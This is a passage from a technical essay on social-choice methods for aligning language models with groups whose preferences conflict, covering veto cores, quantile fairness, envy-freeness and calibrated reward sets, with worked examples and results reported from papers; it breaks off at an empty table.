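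The first expression is the fraction of the whole area inside the small triangle that the cut makes at the group's favourite corner. Always answering *c* gives each group 0.6, so each group prefers 40% of mixtures to that answer.

Rankings of mixtures contain more information than rankings of responses. If group A prefers always getting *c* to a coin toss between *a* and *b*, then *c* must be worth more than half as much to A as *a* is. The method therefore still requires information about how A feels about the compromise relative to A's own best and worst responses, but it never requires a comparison of A's feelings with B's.

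### Veto power

The best-known guarantee based on rankings lets each group veto a share of the options proportional to its size. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, motivate it with an example of 100 people and three options. Sixty people rank the options *x*, *y*, *z*, and forty rank them *y*, *z*, *x*. Majority rule selects *x*, the last choice of forty people. Ianovski and Kondratev suggest that majority rule may be right for choosing a president, who has to work with a majority, but that *x* would be a poor settlement of an armed dispute.

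The economist Hervé Moulin defined the **proportional veto core** in 1981. With $m$ options, a coalition that makes up a share $s$ of the voters can veto $\lceil ms\rceil - 1$ of them. The coalition blocks an option if all its members prefer every option in some set to it, and the coalition has enough vetoes to eliminate everything outside that set. The core consists of the options that no coalition blocks. In the example with 100 people, the forty and the sixty can each veto one option. The forty block *x* and the sixty block *z*, so only *y* is in the core.

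Rounding makes this protection weak when there are few options. If groups A and B must choose one response from *a*, *b* and *c*, and B has a share of 0.3, then B gets no vetoes and A gets two. A vetoes *b* and *c*, so the core contains only *a*.

The volumetric version has no rounding and includes all mixtures of the three responses. A coalition with share $s$ blocks a policy if there is a set of policies that all its members prefer to it, and that set fills at least $1-s$ of the volume. To block a policy, group B therefore needs to prefer at least 70% of the mixtures to it, and group A at least 30%. The formal definition adds a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ to this threshold.

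| Policy | Mixtures A prefers | Mixtures B prefers | Blocked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| always *a* | 0% | 100% | B |
| *a* 70%, *b* 30% | 22.5% | 85% | B, and both groups together |
| always *c* | 40% | 40% | A |
| *a* 25%, *c* 75% | 22.5% | 66.25% | nobody |

The veto core also guarantees efficiency, up to the tolerance, because the two groups together can block any policy if both prefer some set of positive volume to it. Both groups prefer 7.5% of mixtures to the second policy in the table.

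The policy that maximises Nash welfare, in the last row, is in the veto core. So is every other mixture of *a* and *c* that gives *c* between 71% and 87% of the time. At 87%, A's utility is 0.65, which is less than its proportional share of 0.7. A proportional share of vetoes therefore does not guarantee a proportional share of utility, and the converse also fails.

The core can be empty if a coalition's members don't have to agree on one set. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows this with two voters who rank three options in opposite orders. Each voter can veto the option they like least. If it were enough for each of them to prefer some option to the middle one, they could together block that too, even with different replacements in mind, leaving no option in the core.

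With the requirement, a simple procedure always finds a policy in the core. The $n$ people take turns, and each crosses out $1/n$ of the original volume, choosing the remaining policies they like least. Suppose a policy survives and a coalition with share $s$ wants to block it. Its members together crossed out a fraction $s$ of the volume. The surviving policy was available throughout, so each member likes it at least as much as anything they crossed out. The policies they all prefer to it therefore fill at most $1-s$ of the volume, which is too little to block it, given the tolerance.

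Alamdari and colleagues implement each turn as a linear constraint requiring the policy to give that person at least a certain reward. They find this minimum by binary search, estimating the volume at each step. The order of the turns affects the result. If all of group A's members go first, the surviving policy gives *c* about 87% of the time, compared with about 71% if all of B's go first. Going last is an advantage because the earlier people have already used up their vetoes.

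### Quantile fairness

A second guarantee compares how well each person does under a policy with how well they would do under one drawn at random from the polytope. A policy is ***q*-quantile fair** if everyone finds it at least as good as a fraction $q$ of all policies. In the example, always answering *c* is 0.6-quantile fair, and no policy does better, since raising one group above 0.6 pushes the other below it.

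Alamdari and colleagues prove that a policy with $q \geq 1/e$, or about 37%, always exists, regardless of how many people there are and how much they disagree. The policy in the proof is the centroid of the polytope, which is the average of all its points. A theorem by the mathematician Branko Grünbaum states that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex shape leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. Everyone's ranking corresponds to such a cut, so everyone finds the centroid at least as good as 37% of policies. With $\ell$ pairs of states and actions, the exact bound is

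$$q = \Big(\frac{\ell-1}{\ell}\Big)^{\ell-1}$$

which is 44% for one question with three responses. The centroid in the example gives each response a third of the time and reaches 47%.

This bound is the best possible. Suppose there are $\ell$ responses and $\ell$ people, each of whom objects to a different response and likes the rest equally. Any policy gives some response with probability at least $1/\ell$. The person who objects to that response considers the policy at least as good as another only if the other gives that response at least as often. Such policies make up at most the fraction above. The paper's own example, which gives each person a different favourite, doesn't prove that the bound is the best possible, because an equal mixture then reaches about 63% when there are many responses.

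The guarantee is much stronger than the one for allocating indivisible items, the problem for which quantile fairness was first proposed. There, the researchers who introduced the idea could guarantee only half as much, $1/(2e)$ or about 18%, and only if an unproven conjecture in combinatorics is true. Without the conjecture, they could guarantee about 5% for additive values. The guarantee is stronger here because the average of all policies is itself a policy, whereas averaging all allocations would split items that cannot be divided.

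The centroid does not depend on people's preferences, so it only proves that an acceptable policy exists. To find the best policy, the algorithm tries a value of $q$, calculates the reward each person would need to reach that quantile, and solves a linear program to check whether one policy can give everyone that much. It raises or lowers $q$ until it is close to the highest possible value. Among the policies that achieve this value, it picks the one with the highest total reward, which makes the result efficient.

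Alamdari and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inspection problem. Each of five warehouses could be in a normal, risky or incident state, giving 243 combined states, and the system could inspect at most one at a time. In one scenario, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten people cared about random subsets of the warehouses. The table shows average results over ten instances. A Gini index of 0 means that everyone is equally well off, and a higher Nash welfare is better.

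| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Leximin | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda by volume | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Highest quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The comparison's setup favours the ranking methods. The simulation multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor, and the average and leximin rules used the resulting rewards unadjusted, but the evaluation then put everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who distrusted the raw scales could have rescaled them before applying either rule. The experiment doesn't include that option or a policy trained to maximise Nash welfare, so it shows that raw scales can do a lot of damage, but not that volume is the best remedy.

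Borda by volume scores a policy by adding up the fraction of policies that each person ranks below it. It did well here without being designed for fairness, but it does not protect minorities. In the example with groups A and B, it always answers *a*. Quantile fairness protects B, and it is unaffected when B's utilities are divided by five, a change that altered the maxmin rule's result. But like maxmin, it ignores group size.

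### Is volume a neutral yardstick?

Volume depends on how the developer describes the policy space, so the veto core can change even when nobody's opinions do. Suppose somebody lists a second wording of *a* that everyone considers equivalent to the first. The triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and more of its volume lies near the two versions of *a*. Group A now prefers 44% of mixtures to the policy that gives *a* 25% and *c* 75% of the time, so it blocks that policy. The veto core moves from mixtures that give *c* between 71% and 87% of the time to mixtures that give it between 47% and 59% of the time. A second wording of *b* would instead bring the policy of always answering *c* into the core.

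With a real language model the problem is worse, because most of the text it could produce is nonsense. If the list includes a thousand nonsense responses, a random mixture produces nonsense more than 99% of the time on average. Group B would then prefer always getting *a* to almost every mixture, and it could no longer block *a* because its veto would cover only options that nobody would have chosen.

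One response is to replace volume with the probability that a language model would produce an option. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) does this for the task the Habermas Machine performs, selecting a single statement on behalf of a group. A coalition with share $s$ blocks a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set to it, and that set has total probability above $1-s$. Nonsensical statements then have little effect, because the model rarely produces them.

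They defend the dependence on the model as a feature. In one example, 99 of 100 sampled statements are neutral summaries and one insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze rule, which the Habermas Machine uses, is designed to ignore duplicates. If voters regard the 99 summaries as interchangeable, the rule treats the choice as one summary against one insult, and the insult wins. Under the veto core, even a small minority can block the insult because the summaries they prefer have 99% of the probability.

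The outcome can nevertheless depend on the choice of model. If A and B must choose a single response, B can block *a* only if *b* and *c* together have more than 70% of the probability. The core therefore contains only *a* if the model produces *a* more than 30% of the time. Below 30%, it contains only *c*, provided that *b* stays below 70%. Chooi and colleagues use a similar example, in which the population is divided equally between two statements and the core contains whichever one the model produces more often. They accept that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and suggest a base model, a model tuned for the purpose, or one that writes from the perspective of a randomly chosen voter. With the last option, if each voter's perspective produces that voter's favourite, the probabilities are 70% for *a* and 30% for *b*, so the core contains only *a*, the majority's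 favourite.

Their algorithm samples a list of statements, then has randomly chosen voters delete the worst remaining statement, one voter at a time, until one is left. The number of statements it needs doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it is large. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, their formula gives about 10,800 statements. If voters only compare pairs, that means up to 58 million comparisons, so in practice a model would have to stand in for the voters. In tests with preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, the method reliably found statements close to the core, while Schulze and plurality voting sometimes chose statements far from it. Language models that wrote a compromise directly also did well, except when poorly tuned to the population.

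The weights can also come from the voters. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) weights each option by the number of people who rank it among their top *k*. With *k* = 1, two wordings of *a* split the first-place votes that *a* alone would get, so adding a paraphrase doesn't increase A's power. But *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes *k* as controlling the tradeoff between majority power and minority protection, and *k* = 1 favors the majority most. Counting every option equally fully protects minorities, but it also makes the core sensitive to paraphrases.

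The objection that volume is not neutral is correct. The measure on the policy space has much the same influence as the utility scales it replaces, but it is easier to scrutinise. A developer can publish this distribution before collecting any feedback, and anyone can sample from it and argue that it favours one side. Few people would notice the scale of a learned reward, which is a by-product of training.

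### Shares of the answers

The simplest proportional rule, which social choice theorists call **random dictatorship**, picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite response. In the example, it gives *a* 70% of the time and *b* 30%. The rule needs no measure on the policies, and adding paraphrases of a response only divides a group's share between different wordings.

The 70/30 lottery gives each group exactly its proportional share, but the Nash-optimal policy is better for B and no worse for A. The rankings show that A prefers *c* to *b* and B prefers *c* to *a*, but not by how much, so *c* could be worth almost nothing to either group. In that case A needs *a* 70% of the time to get its share of utility, and B needs *b* the remaining 30%. A rule that uses only these rankings and guarantees both shares must therefore choose the 70/30 lottery, even when another policy would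 be better.

It would help to ask people one more question, whether they prefer *c* to a coin toss between *a* and *b*. If members of both groups do, replacing equal amounts of *a* and *b* with *c* makes everyone better off. Each group only compares its own prospects, so even someone who rejects all comparisons between people can accept the improvement.

### Inferring the shares from comparisons

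A developer usually has anonymous pairwise comparisons and doesn't know how many people prefer each response to all the others. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, by Kim, Zhang, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, asks how close a policy can get to random dictatorship with such data. A group here consists of everyone with the same favourite response. The paper requires a rule to satisfy four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** if people move a response up their rankings, its probability doesn't fall.
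- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy doesn't give the worse one more often.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** the probability of each group's favourite is at least some positive fraction $\alpha$ of the group's share of the population.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group that misreports its preferences can't push its favourite above a ceiling that rises with the group's size, and the ceiling reaches 100% only for a group that is the whole population.

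This version of Pareto efficiency concerns single responses, so it permits the 70/30 lottery, which is inefficient only compared with other mixtures. Idealised RLHF and Nash learning both violate the last two axioms, while random dictatorship satisfies all four.

However, random dictatorship is impossible to carry out with anonymous comparisons, because different populations can produce the same data. In the example, 70% of comparisons favour *a* over *b*, *a* over *c*, and *c* over *b*. The results would be the same if 40% of people ranked the responses *a*, *c*, *b*, 30% ranked them *b*, *a*, *c*, and 30% ranked them *c*, *a*, *b*. The correct lottery would then be 40% *a*, 30% *b* and 30% *c*.

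The data do limit how large each group can be. Everyone whose favourite is $y_i$ chooses it in every comparison, so the group can't be larger than the lowest share of comparisons that $y_i$ wins against any rival:

$$u_i = \min_{y \neq y_i} P(y_i \succ y)$$

The method gives each response a probability proportional to this upper bound. In the example, the bounds are 0.7 for *a*, 0.3 for *b* and 0.3 for *c*, which add up to 1.3. The policy therefore returns *a* 54% of the time and *b* and *c* 23% each. Since no group can be larger than its bound, each group's favourite gets at least $1/1.3$, or 77%, of the group's true share. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons alone.

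If group B ranked *c* last, *c* would lose every comparison with *a*. Its bound would fall to 0, and the method would recover the 70/30 lottery exactly. B could also cause this by falsely ranking *c* last, which would raise its favourite's probability from 23% to 30%. Under the axiom, this is a gain for B, but B's utility would fall from 0.37 to 0.30 because it would lose a compromise it values. Both proportional alignment and the bound on manipulation depend only on first choices.

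Proportional alignment also conflicts with majority rule. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other by a majority, as *a* does in the example. No rule can satisfy proportional alignment and always give the Condorcet winner with certainty, because people with other favourites would get nothing. The paper therefore proposes a softmax relaxation, which moves gradually from one to the other:

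$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i\,e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j u_j\,e^{\lambda u_j}}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the proportional policy. As $\lambda$ grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest bound, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the example, *a* gets 64% with $\lambda = 1$ and more than 98% with $\lambda = 10$.

The first experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and sampled 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. RLHF and Nash learning beat a uniformly random recommendation 78% of the time, but left at least one group with no chance of seeing its favourite. The proportional policy won only 60% of the time, but every group's favourite got at least 49% of the group's share on average across the runs. The bounds averaged 0.189 per film, which guarantees only about 26%, so the method did better than its worst case. Raising $\lambda$ increased the win rate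 to 78% but reduced the alignment to zero.

The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, on the simulated preferences of two groups that differed in the expertise, informativeness or style they wanted. The proportional version's alignment scores in these three categories were 0.54, 0.14 and 0.75, compared with 0.52, 0.14 and 0.80 for ordinary DPO. The proportional version had almost no advantage, and it takes more resources to train. The scores are also uncertain, because another language model classified each answer by the group it suited.

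## The case for different behaviour for different groups, where envy-freeness applies directly

All the rules so far produce a single policy for groups A and B. But a chatbot mostly answers one person at a time, and it can give different people different answers. If it answers *a* to members of A and *b* to members of B, each group has a utility of 1, whereas no shared policy gives both groups more than 0.6.

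The argument for separate behaviour is that many conflicts over a model exist only because the developer trains a single policy. Giving B *b* takes nothing from A, whereas an apple that Nora eats is gone for Sam. A compromise would therefore leave both groups 0.4 worse off than separate behaviour would.

Envy-freeness also applies literally when each group has its own policy, so no substitute such as the harm ratio is necessary. In the example, each group values its own policy at 1 and the other's at 0, so neither envies the other.

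### Envy-free classification

Balcan and Noothigattu (2018), in *Envy-Free Classification*, proposed envy-freeness for systems that assign each person an outcome, such as an advertisement or a credit card offer. The system gives each person $x$ an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, $h(x)$. It is envy-free if no person $x$ would prefer another person's $h(x')$ to their own $h(x)$. Bob may get a card with a higher fee than Alice's and still not envy her, because his card's rewards suit him better. For a chatbot, $h(x)$ is the policy the model follows for user $x$.

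Giving everyone their favourite outcome always satisfies this condition, so it only restricts a developer who has other aims. Balcan and Noothigattu represent these aims by assigning a loss to each outcome for each person. For example, an advertiser earns more from some adverts than others, and an AI company may prefer answers that are cheap to produce or unlikely to cause a scandal. The developer then tries to minimise the loss without creating envy.

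Since no system gets everybody right, there is also an approximate version. A system is $(\alpha,\beta)$-envy-free if, for two people drawn at random, the first envies the second by more than $\beta$ with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\Pr_{x,x'}\big[u(x,h(x)) < u(x,h(x')) - \beta\big] \leq \alpha$$

This condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose the chatbot misclassifies a tenth of group B as members of A and gives them *a*. These people are 3% of the population, and they envy only the 27% who get *b*, so about 0.8% of pairs involve envy. The chatbot meets the condition with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0$, even though a tenth of B gets nothing.

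Lotteries can make envy-freeness much cheaper for the developer. Here is an example from the paper with one of its parameters filled in:

| Outcome | Worth to Alice | Loss if Alice gets it | Worth to Bob | Loss if Bob gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The developer would like to give Alice outcome 1 and Bob outcome 3, which has no loss. But Alice values Bob's outcome at 0.1 and her own at 0, so she envies him. Every other fixed assignment has a loss of at least 1. A lottery that gives Alice outcome 1 with probability 0.9 and outcome 2 with probability 0.1 is worth 0.1 to her, the same as Bob's outcome, so she no longer envies him. The expected loss is 0.1. With other numbers, the reduction in loss can be arbitrarily large.

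The lottery reduces the developer's loss, but not to Alice's benefit. One of the fixed assignments with a loss of 1 gives both Alice and Bob their favourite outcomes. The lottery gives Alice only a tenth of that value, because envy-freeness guarantees her only as much as she would get from Bob's outcome.

### From a sample to everyone

A developer can learn the utilities of only a sample of people, and must then decide how to treat everyone else without creating envy. One method treats each new user like the most similar person in the sample. If similar people have similar utilities and nearly everyone has a close enough match, there is little envy. But the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a person.

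Balcan and Noothigattu prove that no other way of extending arbitrary decisions avoids this. Their construction uses $q$ features to describe $4^q$ types of people, and a coin toss decides which of two outcomes each type prefers. Because the preferences of half the types give no information about the other half, any method's choices for the unsampled types are guesses, and with high probability at least one pair in 25 involves substantial envy. With ten features, a sample of half the types contains more than 500,000 people.

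A much smaller sample is enough if the developer considers only simple systems. Suppose each candidate is a mixture of $m$ fixed rules from a family with Natarajan dimension $d$, which measures for how many people the family can vary the outcomes independently. If a candidate is $(\alpha,\beta)$-envy-free on the sampled pairs of people, then with high probability it is $(\alpha+7\gamma,\ \beta+4\gamma)$-envy-free in the population. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of pairs needed is about

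$$n \approx \frac{d\,m^2}{\gamma^2}$$

For a single candidate fixed in advance, this holds because an average over many random pairs is close to the true average. The proof approximates the infinite family with a finite list and applies that fact to every candidate on the list.

The result depends on the number of possible outcomes only through its logarithm, so the huge number of texts a chatbot could write is not an obstacle in itself. However, a family of policies flexible enough to write text probably has a very large dimension. The result is better suited to a design in which a simple rule assigns each user to one of a few trained policies. A linear rule with $q$ features has a dimension of at most $q$.

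Envy-freeness makes less sense when everybody wants the same thing. If one outcome is good and the other bad, as with a loan, envy-freeness requires everyone to have the same chance of the good one. Balcan and Noothigattu accept that this is unreasonable. The same problem would arise for a chatbot that gives detailed information about drug overdoses only to verified clinicians, since other users who want the information would envy them.

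### Comparing groups instead of people

Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, relax the condition by averaging over groups. **Group envy-freeness** requires that members of group $G$ value their own outcomes, on average, at least as much as those of group $G'$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(x,h(x')) - u(x,h(x)) \mid x \in G,\ x' \in G'\big] \leq 0$$

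**Group equitability** requires the two groups to have equal average utility for their own outcomes, which means comparing utilities across groups. Hossain and colleagues argue that utility in machine learning can often be read as a probability of getting the preferred outcome or as a financial effect, which makes it comparable between people.

The criteria come apart easily in the example with groups A and B:

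| A gets | B gets | Utilities | Group envy-free | Group equitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | 1 and 1 | yes | yes |
| *c* | *c* | 0.6 and 0.6 | yes | yes |
| *a* | *a* | 1 and 0 | yes | no |
| *a* | *c* | 1 and 0.6 | yes | no |
| *b* | *a* | 0 and 0 | no | yes |

Equitability permits the last row, where both groups get the answer they hate. In the row above it, A gets its favourite and B gets only a compromise, but this is still envy-free because B would not want A's answer.

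The choice of groups also helps in the loan and overdose cases, because a developer can limit comparisons to equally qualified people, such as verified clinicians in two countries. When everyone wants the same outcome, both criteria then reduce to conditions known from research on fair prediction, such as giving qualified members of each group the same chance of a loan.

A developer can't add either guarantee to a finished system without learning what people want. Hossain and colleagues prove that a system with no information about utilities can guarantee group envy-freeness in both directions only by treating everyone in both groups identically. Equitability is even harder to guarantee, because everyone must then get a uniformly random outcome.

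### What the criteria can cost the developer

Either criterion can raise the developer's loss a lot. Suppose two groups of equal size each value one of two outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, and the developer's loss equals the user's gain. The policy that minimizes this loss gives each group the outcome it doesn't want, and the developer loses nothing.

Write $P_{g,y}$ for the probability that a member of group $g$ gets outcome $y$, where group 1 wants outcome 1 and group 2 wants outcome 2. Group envy-freeness in both directions requires

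$$P_{1,1} \geq P_{2,1} \quad\text{and}\quad P_{2,2} \geq P_{1,2}$$

Each group's probabilities add up to 1, so adding the two conditions gives $P_{1,1}+P_{2,2} \geq 1$. The average loss per person is half that sum, so it rises from 0 to at least 0.5, out of a maximum of 1.

For equitability, Hossain and colleagues change the losses so that outcome 1 gives the developer a loss of 1 and outcome 2 a loss of 0, whoever gets them. The policy with the lowest loss gives everybody outcome 2, which leaves group 1 with zero utility. Equal utilities require $P_{1,1} = P_{2,2} = 1 - P_{2,1}$, so half the people must get outcome 1, and the average loss is again 0.5.

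In each case, the developer loses nothing by meeting the other criterion, because giving both groups what they don't want is equitable and giving everybody outcome 2 is envy-free. So neither criterion always causes the smaller loss. Both cases assume that the developer's interests conflict sharply with some users' interests. A developer whose only aim is to satisfy users would give everyone their favourite outcome and lose nothing by requiring envy-freeness.

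Hossain and colleagues also simulated targeted advertising, with five adverts, four groups, and utilities and losses generated at random from people's features. Training with a penalty for group envy cut that envy by at least about half compared with minimising the loss alone. The equivalent penalty for unequal utilities cut the inequality by at least about 30%. Both penalties raised the loss, but group envy-freeness was much less restrictive than equitability, which requires equal utilities. Penalising envy between individuals gave slightly fairer results at a slightly higher loss, but training took far longer. The simulation used no real users or adverts, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about any actual product.

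### Free choice from a poor menu

If a developer trains several policies and lets each user pick one, the result is always envy-free, because each user could have picked any other user's policy. A market with equal budgets is envy-free for the same reason.

This holds no matter how bad the menu is. If the developer offers only *a*, everybody picks *a* and nobody envies anybody, but group B gets nothing from it. Similarly, if the chatbot that misclassified a tenth of B as members of A misclassified all of them, it would eliminate envy, because nobody would have *b*.

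Envy-freeness therefore needs to be paired with efficiency. A menu with only *a* is inefficient because adding *b* would make B better off and A no worse off. Efficiency has to be judged against the menus the developer could have built, because within a menu that contains only *a*, always answering *a* counts as efficient for lack of an alternative.

Training and testing each policy costs money, so the developer will offer only a few. If the budget covers two policies and three groups have different favourites, someone has to decide which group doesn't get its favourite. A menu that serves the two largest groups is efficient and envy-free, but the third group has the same complaint that B had against a single policy. All the earlier disagreements about averages, minimums and proportional shares then apply to the choice of menu.

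Letting groups choose from a menu of systems can also hide unfair treatment. Some researchers define envy between groups by whether one group would prefer to have the other's system make its decisions. Hossain and colleagues object that the other group's system could recognise outsiders and treat them badly. For example, a chatbot could offer B the policy it made for A, but recognise B's members by how they write and give them useless answers. B's members would then have no reason to switch to A's policy, so they would not count as envious under this definition. Group envy-freeness avoids this problem by comparing what each group receives.

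For a chatbot, the fair comparison is between the answers that different users get to the same question, since an answer to someone else's question is of little use. An auditor could make this comparison without access to the model by sending identical prompts from accounts with different histories.

### Several rewards without named groups

To build a menu, a developer must find out which preferences exist. MaxMin-RLHF does this by clustering annotators. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) personalises rewards while drawing on what users have in common. Both approaches require data that show which comparisons came from the same person.

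Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do without that information. They learn a small set of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that add up to 1, and treat each reward as a voter. The set is **pairwise calibrated** if the weighted vote on every pair of responses matches the share of annotators who prefer each one. Allowing for error, the set is $\varepsilon$-calibrated if

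$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j \mathbf{1}[r_j(y) > r_j(y')] - P(y \succ y')\Big)^2\Big] \leq \varepsilon$$

where the average is over prompts and pairs of responses. The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward.

A small set of rewards can closely approximate the preferences of a population of any size. Suppose someone draws $k$ annotators at random and gives each one's true reward a weight of $1/k$. If a share $p$ of the population prefers one response, the expected squared error for that pair is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some draw must do at least as well as the average, so there is a set of 25 rewards with a mean squared error across pairs of at most 0.01, or about 10 percentage points for a typical pair. However, nobody observes people's true rewards, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even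 for a single prompt with known vote shares.

Their practical method builds the set one reward at a time. It trains the first on the annotators' vote shares and each later one on the errors that remain, readjusting the weights after each addition. They fitted eight rewards, based on Llama-3-8B, to each of four datasets with several annotators per comparison. One dataset used model scores instead of human annotators. Two to four rewards were enough to match the vote shares on new prompts better than any single reward could, even one that always sided with the majority, and the gains tapered off at around six.

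That is an easy standard to meet. A single reward that always matches the preference of a 70% majority predicts 100% support, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts a probability, which may be close to 70%. More relevantly, the rewards in each set ranked new responses differently, so they could support policies that differ in substance. The test for this used the best of 100 sampled responses instead of trained policies, and it didn't measure whether any user would be happier.

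Perfect calibration doesn't ensure that a minority's favourite is on the menu. In the example, the true population ranks the responses *a*, *c*, *b* (70%) or *b*, *c*, *a* (30%). The following set gives the same vote on every pair:

| Weight | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | *a*, *c*, *b* |
| 30% | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 30% | *c*, *b*, *a* |

No reward here ranks *b* first. If the developer trains a policy on each reward and lets users choose, the best B can get is *c*. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and note that learning how often each response comes first would take richer feedback, such as rankings of several responses.

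Removing extreme views can also hurt a minority. To keep offensive rewards out of the set, the paper proposes dropping any that disagree with the population much more often than the best possible reward does, and proves that this can be done with little loss of calibration. But suppose 90% of people share one ranking and 10% have the reverse. The minority's reward disagrees with a random annotator 90% of the time, nine times the lowest possible rate. A cutoff at five times the lowest possible rate would remove it, however reasonable the minority's view is.

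How a developer uses the set matters as much as how it is trained. Halpern and colleagues describe three options: show users several answers or a consensus drawn from them, pick the policy that suits each user, or sample a policy in proportion to its weight. Only picking a policy for each user gives different groups different behaviour. Sampling gives everyone the same lottery, much like random dictatorship.

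### Personalised models that still favour common tastes

Many systems infer what a user wants from past behaviour, so how well they serve someone with unusual tastes depends on how accurate that inference is. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tested three personalised reward models and found that all of them predicted the choices of people with common tastes more accurately. The method with the largest gap predicted 89% of the majority's choices correctly and 34% of the minority's, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This is likely because common tastes supply most of the training signal, even when the model has information about each user.

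PAFO tries to predict minority groups' preferences more accurately without becoming less accurate for the majority. It first trains a personalised reward model on everyone's comparisons and uses it as the majority's specialist. It then fine-tunes a copy on each minority group's data to make that group's specialist. Finally, it trains one combined model to reproduce the difference in reward that the specialist for the user's group gives the two responses in each comparison. The combined model takes a user's identity and history as input but doesn't need group labels when it is used.

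The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly, first for the minority and then for the majority. In the Personal-LLM data, the minority is the 15% of users with the least common tastes. In the DSP data, it is three types of user, each making up 5% of the population.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM | DSP |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward for everyone | 56.7 / 87.9 | 31.5 / 78.8 |
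| Personalised | 70.3 / 89.3 | 69.7 / 78.4 |
| Personalised, extra weight on minority data | 73.3 / 90.1 | 72.7 / 76.4 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7 / 74.5 | 82.7 / 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 / 91.1 | 74.5 / 78.7 |

PAFO improves predictions for both groups on both datasets compared with the personalised model it starts from, though the majority gains only 0.3 points on DSP. Giving the minority's data extra weight lowered the majority's accuracy there by 2 points. Compared with a single reward for everyone, PAFO leaves the majority's accuracy on DSP unchanged and more than doubles the minority's.

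PAFO still gives the minority only about a third of the gain a specialist model could. On Personal-LLM, the minority specialist improved on the personalised model by 16 points, while PAFO improved on it by less than 5. If users could say which group they belong to, the developer could send minority users to the specialist. This is a practical argument for letting people choose from a menu of models instead of guessing which one suits them.

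Zhao and colleagues use "Pareto fairness" to mean efficiency between groups. The gap they want to narrow is closest to a failure of group equitability. On Personal-LLM, the combined model still predicts the minority's choices 16 points less accurately than the majority's. But minority users have no reason to envy majority users, because answers tailored to the majority would suit them even less. An envy-free system can therefore serve people with unusual tastes badly.

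PAFO groups people by how common their tastes are, and these groups need not match demographic ones. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses demographic skews by building fairness constraints into reward training. Such methods are hard to compare because the field has no standard way to assess personalised preference learning, as Dong, Hu and colleagues point out in *When Personalization Meets Reality*.

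### Where separate answers run into trouble

The case for separate behaviour assumes that people care only about the answers they get themselves. Members of A may also care what the model tells B, especially on moral questions. Suppose each group loses $d$ when the other gets its own favourite answer, and nobody objects to *c*. Separate answers then give each group $1-d$, which beats the 0.6 from a shared compromise only if $d$ is below 0.4. Envy-freeness doesn't cover this objection, because A objects to B getting the answer but doesn't want it for itself. One reply is that such preferences deserve no weight, which is a dispute about whose preferences count. The reply is weaker when the answer leads B to do something that harms A.

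Some questions also need a single public answer. A model that drafts a statement for a whole town, or advises A and B in the same conversation, can't give each side its own version. In their paper on calibrated rewards, Halpern and colleagues accept that for highly contested issues a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views. They add that frequent refusals make a model less useful, and that seemingly neutral answers may be framed in a biased way. A neutral answer is still chosen for everyone, so the developer needs a rule for shared policies on these questions.

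The most common worry is still that people will hear only what they already think, and in their survey Halpern and colleagues note calls to limit personalisation. The paper on calibrated rewards presents a small set of policies as a partial safeguard, since nobody gets a model tailored to them individually. But a small set doesn't solve the problem by itself, because two policies are enough to tell A and B only what each wants to hear.

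Showing people several answers is a more direct remedy. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, suggest doing this when preferences are legitimately contested. A user from group B could then read *b* first and still see the case for *a*. Showing both answers loses some of the advantage of separate answers if people dislike seeing the other side, and it helps only if they read past the first answer.

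## What fairness guarantees cost in total welfare

Protecting group B under a shared policy means giving group A less of what it wants. People who prioritize efficiency object that this can lower average welfare, and their objection is stronger when the loss is larger.

Three operations researchers, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis, named this loss the **price of fairness** in 2011. Write $W(\pi)$ for the average welfare of a policy and $\pi^*$ for the shared policy that maximises it. The price of choosing $\pi$ instead is

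$$\text{PoF}(\pi) = \frac{W(\pi^*) - W(\pi)}{W(\pi^*)}$$

The table gives the price for several policies in the example with groups A and B.

| Policy | Why choose it | Utility of A | Utility of B | Average | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
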